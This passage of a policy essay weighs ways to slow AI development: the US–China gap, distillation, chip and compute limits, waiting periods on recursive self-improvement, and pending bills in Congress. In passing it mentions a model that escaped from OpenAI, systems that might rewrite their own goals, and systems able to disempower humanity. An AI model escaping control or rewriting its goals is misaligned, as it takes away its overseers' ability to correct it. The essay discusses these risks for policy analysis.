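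As in the earlier race between careful and careless developers, the extra time from a slowdown could offset the added risk of a less safe country finishing first. Suppose an American AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a Chinese one has a 30% chance, and a US slowdown raises the chance that China finishes first from 10% to 25%. The overall risk rises from 21% to 22.5%. If American developers used the time to cut their own risk from 20% to 18%, the overall risk would return to 21%.

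Some people fear Chinese control of AI for political reasons, regardless of accident risk. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Amodei as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Stein-Perlman thought control by China would be moderately worse, but less important than safety. For someone who agrees with Amodei, the example above omits most of what is at stake.

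### How far behind Chinese developers are

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put the gap at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

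Others think the American lead has almost gone. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to roughly two or three while the United States tightened export controls. Stanford's AI Index found that the best American model's lead on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, as War on the Rocks notes. But a leaderboard percentage can't be converted into months, and Asia Society relies partly on how much people use Chinese models, which also reflects their low price.

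These lower estimates also look dated. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best-supported estimate is a gap of six or seven months.

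However, people have not agreed how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Qian thinks people keep finding new reasons to worry, such as China's electricity, data or talent, and that these matter little for the frontier in the short run. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

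### Fast-following

Fast-following means staying close behind a leader by learning from its models, papers and proven methods. ChinaTalk calls it "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. The best-known method is distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that 800,000 examples from a powerful DeepSeek model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Chinese companies also learn which ideas work without running the failed experiments themselves. They can buy training data and practice environments a few months after the frontier companies do, for a fraction of the price. They may also steal secrets or weights.

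In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American AI slowed down. It started from Epoch's gap of about seven months and estimated how large the gap would be without fast-following, using figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute also estimates, from experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

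ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind US companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't fast-follow. It thinks fast-following helps them slightly more than distillation alone, since distillation is only one part of it. The real lead may be about two months longer than the figures suggest, because Epoch counts from public release and US companies hold models back.

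The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have made real innovations. If he is right, they could do better without distillation than ChinaTalk expects. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that distillation probably makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power but not a tenfold one, and calls the evidence patchy. In its comparison, distilling R1 into smaller models saved several times the pretraining compute on one science benchmark and orders of magnitude more on a mathematics benchmark. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise calls the benefits "very jagged". Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But Epoch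 and the Institute for Progress both rely on experiments with R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Limits on computing power or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of US slowdown. In one, a law or agreement restricts research inputs by capping computing power or limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects that American companies would then lose a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it.

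The reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the step before. In the Institute for Progress's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, or about 3.25 months for each of the four doublings. The table shows how the lead would change if US developers gave up some of their computing power. It uses two assumptions about distillation because nobody knows whether distillation would become less valuable as the gap narrowed.

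| US computing power | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation closes half the gap | Lead if distillation is worth a fixed 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times China's (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times (US gives up half) | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times (US gives up three quarters) | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 0 |

US developers could therefore give up half their computing power and still lead, but if they gave up three quarters, they might lose the whole lead. These are rough long-run figures. Estimates of the computing advantage also differ, and Parrack puts it at nine to one. If computing power translates into lead time at the same rate, that would give a lead of only about 10 months without distillation.

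Parrack also compares research speeds. A leading US developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. If the same relationship between computing power and speed holds, a US developer that halved its research computing would slow to about 70% of its former speed and still be about a third faster than its rival. Parrack considers the objection that the comparison would favor the United States less if China pooled its companies' computing power and the United States couldn't.

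Parrack also doubts that a slower pace would be as damaging as it seems, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model weights overnight, so time spent on security protects it.

How long the US could slow down before China took the lead depends partly on how much Chinese progress relies on copying American work. Suppose a restriction halved the speed of American progress. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would gain half a month every month and close a seven-month gap in 14 months. But if they would be 13.5 months behind using only their own resources, catching up would take 27 months, because they can't copy what nobody has built yet. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the same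 distinction between "homegrown" capabilities and those derived from the United States, and argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down.

The effect of limiting automated research is harder to quantify. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies can run more of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. A limit would give up that advantage. Chinese researchers suggest that recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. If so, the limit would be safer to impose, because China couldn't quickly gain the same advantage.

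### Holding models back before release

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Chinese developers mostly learn from released models, so they would have to wait longer for each one. In ChinaTalk's example, companies hold models for six extra months, and fast-following is worth about six months of progress. Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change.

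The effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on released American models. Take a seven-month gap, and ignore the holds that companies already practise:

| Situation | Gap to the best released US model | Gap to the best unreleased US model |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month hold, Chinese developers rely on released models for everything | 7 months | 13 months |
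| Six-month hold, Chinese developers don't rely on them at all | 1 month | 7 months |

If Chinese developers rely entirely on released American models, a six-month release delay makes everyone's products arrive six months later. The public gap stays at seven months, but the gap to what American companies have in-house grows to 13 months. If Chinese developers don't rely on released models at all, they nearly catch up with the products on sale but not with the in-house models. Their actual reliance is somewhere in between, so a release delay probably leaves the in-house gap the same or widens it. Extending the delay beyond about six or seven months would not widen the gap further, because Chinese developers would then do better on their own.

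This scenario is good for the US lead but does much less for safety than a real slowdown. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. Longer testing could stop companies from releasing a model that helps people attack computer systems, but one of the models that escaped from OpenAI in July was an unreleased prototype. A company that holds back a powerful model for six extra months may also use it to build the next one.

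Delays would also cost companies revenue, which they need to buy chips. ChinaTalk expects the companies to lose customers, but not necessarily to Chinese developers. The shift of customers from Anthropic to OpenAI after GPT-6 Astra came out suggests that many would prefer another American company if one were available.

### Restrictions aimed at China

A government worried about losing its lead can also impose restrictions that slow its rival. In the earlier formula, these aim for a large y and an x of zero. Anthropic advocates tighter chip controls and action against distillation, arguing that the US should not make it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures.

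Chips are China's weak point. American companies make about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and American chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies have bought permitted chips, including more than a million graphics cards meant mostly for gaming and design, and smuggled some restricted ones. Their biggest source is rented chips in data centres abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

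A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice by requiring data centres outside the United States to get a licence before supplying Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold roughly equal to 750 H100 chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that operators already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the deadline is February 17, 2027 and that officials will review requests case by case.

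Moonshot is particularly exposed because it prefers to train on computing power rented overseas. The company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to it entirely, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters. Computing power available in China could not make up the shortfall. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. If each release were as large an advance as before, Moonshot would advance half as fast, and American companies could also slow by half without losing ground to it.

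That figure is one unnamed person's forecast for a single company under a complete cutoff. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is late with its own flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Chan told VOA that these defences hurt sooner than the chip rule, because distilled data improves existing models, while the rule mainly affects the large pretraining runs behind new flagships.

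Companies are already looking for ways around both measures. Moonshot has sought computing power in Europe, and it began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. The threshold also allows smaller clusters. At MIRI's lower rate of algorithmic progress, 750 H100s could match a model trained with 10^26 operations about 17 months from now. At the older rate, that could take about three and a half years. Without frontier models to learn from, Chinese developers might take longer.

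The rule may help China's chip industry in the longer term. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia, who called it a possible "accelerator" for domestic alternatives. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will have gained perhaps a year or two and lost its best means of slowing China later.

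Anthropic says its new defences against distillation have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will last, because resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies and sell users' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its coding skills, since the code and most of the steps an agent takes remain visible, and a copier can check code by running it.

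If the defences do work, Chinese companies will have to become more independent. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has already chosen to. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned distillation from other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it "difficult to truly surpass" the frontier. The Information gave a different reason for the ban, fear of the White House, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Zhang conceded that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind.

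In the half-speed example, blocking distillation would not by itself change when Chinese developers overtake, because that depends on what they can do alone, but it would bring the date forward if it pushed them to build those abilities faster. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and suggests that American companies may regret cutting the rope. A rival that relies on distillation slows down when the frontier does, which is useful to anyone who wants to slow the frontier.

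### What Chinese officials and researchers say

Stein-Perlman thought it "very unlikely" that China would voluntarily follow US regulation, and China's official reaction in 2026 supports his prediction. The state-run Global Times presented the slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only hamper the global governance of AI.

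This reading has some basis. Amodei's September essay paired the slowdown with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and he wants to keep the lead of democracies as large as possible. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, which has turned out to be at least partly wrong. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Beijing has also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses the issue to contain Chinese AI. One-sided restrictions may therefore make China less willing to join an agreement, a drawback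 that Stein-Perlman also listed.

People who oppose a slowdown can still support safety rules. At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gao Wen, who had called development "paramount", said restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, the Free Press Journal reports. Those restrictions would be narrower than the ones Amodei wants, but they would address some of his concerns. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategies, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. Like Amodei, he cited civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and he called for compulsory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

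Beijing may also restrict Chinese developers for its own reasons. The White House in effect began pre-approving frontier models after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether the Chinese government will react the same way when a Chinese company builds a comparable model. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang expected that to happen before the end of 2026. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but in May the government confirmed that it was speeding up work on one.

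After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. The status of both is unclear. The Free Press Journal reported no sign that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met to discuss the subject at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Gong said the two countries should start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

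## Restrictions designed to slow dangerous work more than safe work

Chip export controls target a country. A rule can also target a kind of work, such as using AI to build better AI, and apply to everyone who does it. Officials then don't have to judge which developers are careful, but they do have to tell one kind of work from another and enforce the rule on developers who would rather ignore it.

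### Waiting periods

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing, which would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Of these, the speed limit targets a particular kind of work most directly, because for a set period a developer could not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei had been less ambitious in June, when he wanted mandatory tests for risks from automated research, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

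Amodei now recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it over time. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without people but could in the near future, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next one immediately.

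A waiting period slows research by less than its length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays them by 2.3 days.

| How much faster the new model makes research | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
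| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows research only a little while each model is a modest improvement on the last, but much more if AI takes over the research. If every model must wait before it helps to build the next, the rule also limits the number of generations a year to 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait, even if training takes no time.

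Four to six generations a year could still be very fast. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The table supports his view for the next few models. A waiting period guards against runaway progress but does little to slow progress at the present rate.

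The rule currently binds only Anthropic, so if Anthropic is a careful developer, the rule slightly favours its less careful rivals. A law would bind Anthropic's American rivals too. It would slow the leaders most, because their models help most with research, and would have almost no effect on a company that mainly copies other people's models. The rule looks much better when safety research is compared with capability research, because Anthropic's safety researchers can use the new model immediately, and for two weeks it speeds up only their work.

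Developers could avoid the waiting period without violating it. Anthropic's period starts after it trains "each model that advances the frontier", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company could release a series of small updates, none of which advances the frontier by much, or keep training a model and say that it isn't finished. A legal version would need a definition that withstands both legal and technical attempts to get around it.

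### Whether the safety exemption defeats the purpose

Safety work can make models more capable, so a delay that exempts safety work may let much capability research continue. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it became a main ingredient of ChatGPT.

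Anthropic's figures give an idea of the size of the exemption. In one week of July, safety work took 12% of the computing that AI agents directed, twice its 6% share of all research computing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The 12% figure is more relevant because a waiting period restricts what a new model does as an agent. If a third of this safety work also advances capabilities, about 4% of the computing that agents direct would still advance capabilities during the wait, which is a small share.

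It could grow, though. A company with idle agents would naturally give them safety work, and if it moved all of them, a third of their effort would still advance capabilities. But Anthropic would then be using about eight times as much agent computing for safety as it did in July, which most supporters of the rule would consider a success. The exemption has to favour safety research over capability research, and it can do that even if it has side effects.

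Relabelling is a harder problem. Higher fuel prices reduced patents for purely dirty car technology but not "grey" patents for more efficient combustion engines, and a waiting period would similarly encourage AI companies to describe their work as grey. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Evaluators who can read the agents' instructions could catch a company that labels its capability research as safety research. They would have more trouble with work that genuinely serves both purposes, and inspection would not reassure anyone who thinks that getting better at building AI is itself the danger.

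### Limiting AI that automates research

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes restricting what companies may build as well as how they use it. Earlier plans for an international AI project usually gave it a monopoly on all training above some amount of computing power. The note argues that this would prohibit the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. It would instead reserve for the project only training runs that are both very large and aimed at dangerous abilities. The most worrying ability is automating machine-learning research or chip design, because that could turn a manageable system into superintelligence very quickly. The proposal also covers AI that could produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

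A company might need permission for every run above the limit. It would get permission if it was trusted, accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. Or the law could make the forbidden kind of system illegal without requiring permission for runs. Forethought considers the permission system more restrictive and the prohibition riskier.

Only a handful of companies can afford such runs, so supervisors could work inside all of them and periodically audit a model's abilities during training. Forethought also expects companies to have little temptation to cheat, since they could earn large profits from permitted AI, and if caught they might lose the right to train more models or see their staff imprisoned. A reader objected that it would be hard to define clearly which AI can "meaningfully" do AI research. Forethought's note compares the rule to the law on financial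 fraud, which works although nobody can list every kind of fraud in advance. The comparison is fair on the question of definitions, but courts mostly punish fraud after it has happened, and a prosecution after an intelligence explosion might be too late.

The line has also become harder to draw because current models are so general. Infobae reports that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and takes part in more than 90% of it. Customers use the same abilities to write ordinary software. A rule against AI that can help with AI research would now cover the main product of every frontier company, unless regulators set the line above those products' current abilities.

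The plan would not restrict companies below the computing limit. It might also miss anyone who took a permitted model and added the forbidden abilities with further training, which is far cheaper than building a model from scratch. Forethought lists this as one of the plan's two main risks, along with failing to cover every dangerous ability, and concedes that these risks could be too difficult to manage. If regulators could keep the two kinds of AI apart, the differential effect would be strongly favourable, because capability research would lose its most powerful tool while medicine and forecasting kept theirs. I am more doubtful than Forethought that regulators could keep them apart.

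### Supporting helpful AI

The other half of Forethought's plan is a form of selective support, which Yudkowsky preferred to regulation in 2001. He wanted to support the builders of Friendly AI, whereas Forethought wants governments to support particular uses of AI. These include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, education for decision-makers, and tools that find trades or treaties both sides would accept. Forethought calls these abilities "artificial wisdom" and hopes they will arrive before dangerous abilities do and help people cope with rapid change.

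Governments could pay for them with grants, subsidies and prizes, or build them as part of the international project. They could also use advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something at a set price if anyone makes it. A commitment to buy a forecasting system that reaches a given score costs nothing if nobody succeeds.

Support restricts nobody, so nobody has a reason to evade it. Forethought adds that countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use helpful AI too, and that some abilities are worth sharing with a rival. For example, the United States and a rival would both gain if each had a system that was good at finding treaties acceptable to both.

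However, money meant for helpful uses might also fund other work. The best forecaster may well be the best general model, in which case a government that buys its forecasts helps fund that model's successor. In the simple race described earlier, a subsidy for careful projects improved their chances but brought the first success forward by about half a year. Support for narrow tools avoids this problem only if the tools are separate from frontier models. That is probably possible for cancer screening, but probably not for policy advice, which draws on knowledge of almost everything.

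### Thresholds

Most of these rules need a cutoff. Computing power is convenient because a developer has to decide how much to use before training begins, and a regulator can check that amount against the developer's chips and electricity use. It's also fairly neutral, since a careless developer needs as many chips as a careful one.

But a limit on computing power is increasingly poor at singling out dangerous models. By Kaplan's account, a limit at 10^26 operations would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A lower limit would cover more of them, but also many models that pose no unusual danger. Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as better methods reduce the computing power required for a given ability.

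A limit on computing power would also lead developers to put more effort into better methods and into the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as they did after GPT-4. This shift would help the most efficient developers, but efficiency is not a sign of care, so neither careful nor careless developers would gain much as a group.

A capability threshold targets the danger itself, but it is hard to know when a model has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that after METR studied the company's acceleration, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to the study by promising the company's own analysis in the following weeks. If a law had required a slowdown at that threshold,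 those weeks would have been spent arguing over whether it applied. Unless outsiders did the measuring, the most honest developers would also trigger the slowdown first.

Some proposals cover only companies above a financial threshold. The June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that this would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. It would miss a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had no customers yet. Anthropic's proposal would cover such a start-up by also counting research spending.

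### The bills in Congress

In December 2026 three bills on frontier AI had serious backing, and Sanders and Casar had proposed a ban. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Bill | Who examines the models | What the government could stop |
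|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The release of dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set bounds |
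| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A new cabinet-level agency | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced development until rules exist |

The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the version introduced in July required developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, with obligations that depended on what a system could do. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Most of this would barely affect companies that already test their models and publish reports. Mowshowitz says that the major companies already test before release and use outside testers, and that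 the difficulty is giving the tests any "teeth". A law like this would mostly slow developers that test and report less than the leading companies, which would favor safer work, but only slightly.

Adam Schiff's argument for the MONITOR Act is close to the one about differential effects. He told a technology conference in October that without common safeguards, companies that put safety first risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. His bill would put every developer through the same approval process, but it applies when a company wants to release a model, and the most capable models are often unreleased. A company could use such a model to build its successor for months without asking for approval. The rule would therefore slow product releases more than it would slow recursive self-improvement.

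Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act would slow the work people fear most. Its three sponsors, including Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing frontier models, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the Act could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

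It also delays most of its measures by 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If AI keeps improving at about twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old rate. A known starting date also gives developers, especially the least scrupulous, a reason to finish their riskiest work before then.

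The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability has the unusual advantage that regulators don't have to identify unsafe projects beforehand, because a developer pays when its AI does harm. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable, but only if they failed to take reasonable care. His version rewards careful developers, while the bill's version, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, rewards developers whose AI turns out to be safe. Neither version helps with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue or causes far more damage than the company could pay for.

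The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further. Developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems even after a new federal agency had set rules and ended the pause. Companies that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". People who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The article also reports that some current employees of AI companies support the bill and that it faces long odds in Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar says the bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement.

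The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than the word suggests. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might qualify. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what most people fear. Inside the United States, the ban would apply equally to careful and careless developers. Developers in other countries would escape it unless the agreements and export controls that the bill calls for succeeded, so the ban's differential effect depends almost entirely on foreign policy.

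### Limits on publishing research and releasing models

Governments and companies can also try to slow the spread of dangerous abilities. In a statement accompanying Chan and Huamani's article, McCandlish said Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's report because the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

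Withholding a new method slows the developers who would have copied it but does little to slow its discoverer. If the followers are less careful than the leader, this slows dangerous work more than safe work. But secrecy can also protect a careless leader from more careful rivals, and it doesn't slow anyone who makes the discovery independently.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on companies publishing safety techniques so that others adopt them. A general ban on publishing frontier research would slow that exchange too. A narrower rule could cover training recipes but not safety methods, although work that serves both purposes would again cause disputes.

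Releasing a model's weights increases the risk of misuse, because nobody can recall them and people who download the model can remove its safeguards. But independent safety researchers need models whose internals they can study, and many can't get that access at a frontier company. A limit on releasing weights that applied only to models above some level of danger would leave them plenty to study. It would bind only companies that obey the law in the country that passed it, and users everywhere could turn to open models from elsewhere, so it works well only while the most capable open models come from places it covers.

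### Chips that can run models but not train them

A restriction can also be built into hardware. In October 2026, Fithian, Holliday and others wrote about inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but not train one. If new AI chips could do only inference, people could keep using AI in hospitals and offices while the computing power available for training stopped growing.

A limit built into the chip doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. It binds a careless developer who buys the chips as tightly as a careful one, so the two groups would comply at much closer rates than under a reporting rule. The main way around the limit is to use existing chips, of which there is an enormous stock. If the world's total AI computing power tripled every year and every new chip were inference-only, chips that can train would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But there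 would still be as many of them as before, and whoever owned the most would keep a long-lasting advantage.

Inference is also a large part of AI research. Agents that write code and design experiments run on finished models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before training adjusts its weights, and a company could move those attempts to the new chips to free the old ones. So the measure would slow large pretraining runs much more than automated research. It would slow safety work relatively little, since testing and monitoring a model mostly require inference. But researchers who train small models to misbehave so they can study them would still have to compete for the old chips.

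Engineers would also have to make the restriction hard to bypass. Training consists largely of the same arithmetic as inference, with extra steps that need more memory and faster connections between chips. A determined developer would look for ways to do those steps slowly, and even chips that are fifty times worse at training are useful to someone who has enough of them.

### An agreement that binds everyone

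If every country joined an agreement and inspectors could verify that all developers obeyed, nobody would get ahead by ignoring it. The United States and China could lead a coalition that enforced limits on training and research like those in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty. People could keep using the AI they already have. Such an agreement would slow careful and careless projects by the same fraction, and exempting safety research would let it progress faster than other AI research.

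Amodei's three-step plan puts coordination with authoritarian governments last and stresses that it is hard to verify. Small gaps in verification matter because an agreement fully stops only the projects that obey it. In the even race from earlier, careful and careless projects each succeed at a rate of 0.1 a year. If an agreement stops all of the careful work and 95% of the careless work, and the rates are constant, the average wait for the first success grows from 5 years to 200, but any success then comes from a careless project.

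Better chips and methods would shorten that wait. If they doubled every project's rate of success every two years, the median wait would be about 2.3 years without the agreement and 11 with it. If the limits on research lengthened the doubling time to four years, the median with the agreement would be about 19 years. A leaky agreement can therefore add more delay than any of the other measures if it restricts research as well as chips. The delay would be worthwhile to someone who expects safety researchers or diplomats to use the extra years well, but harmful to someone who thinks today's careful developers were likely to build AI safely anyway.

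### The pause that Congress might really pass

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, thinks supporters of a pause should pay more attention to what legislators would actually enact. His *Press Play To Continue* responds to an earlier bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would have stopped data centre construction. He argues that even people whose main or only concern is catastrophic risk should oppose the bill.

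His starting point is that AI is developing under fairly lucky conditions. Today's hardware keeps limiting progress, so there is little overhang. Several private companies compete at the frontier, which he prefers to one monopolist or a government. Democracies control most of the supply chain, which gives their citizens some power over the technology. After a pause, the industry might regroup somewhere without those advantages.

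Leicht also argues that a pause could pass only with votes from people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and big technology companies. Most of these causes have bigger lobbies than AI safety, so safety advocates would lose when the details required a compromise. He expects them to get a pause without an export ban, or obstacles to deployment without limits on what companies do internally. Politicians preparing for the presidential primaries would take the domestic victory and promise to negotiate a treaty later.

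Many policies still do some good when only half achieved. Leicht thinks a pause is different because it depends on its least achievable part, an enforceable international treaty. If only the United States stopped, computing power, money and talent would gather in other countries, where American voters have no say. Even one country that refused to join could become the new center of AI development.

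The bills that have appeared since then partly support this. The MONITOR Act would regulate release and leave internal development largely alone, the kind of half-measure Leicht predicted. The Sanders–Casar summary sets out a ban with criminal penalties but makes international agreements an aim of American policy, so the domestic ban could well come before any agreement. However, the SAFE AI Act would cover internal use and limit the growth of capabilities, which he expected a coalition like this to trade away. It is still a discussion draft, so negotiations over it have barely begun.

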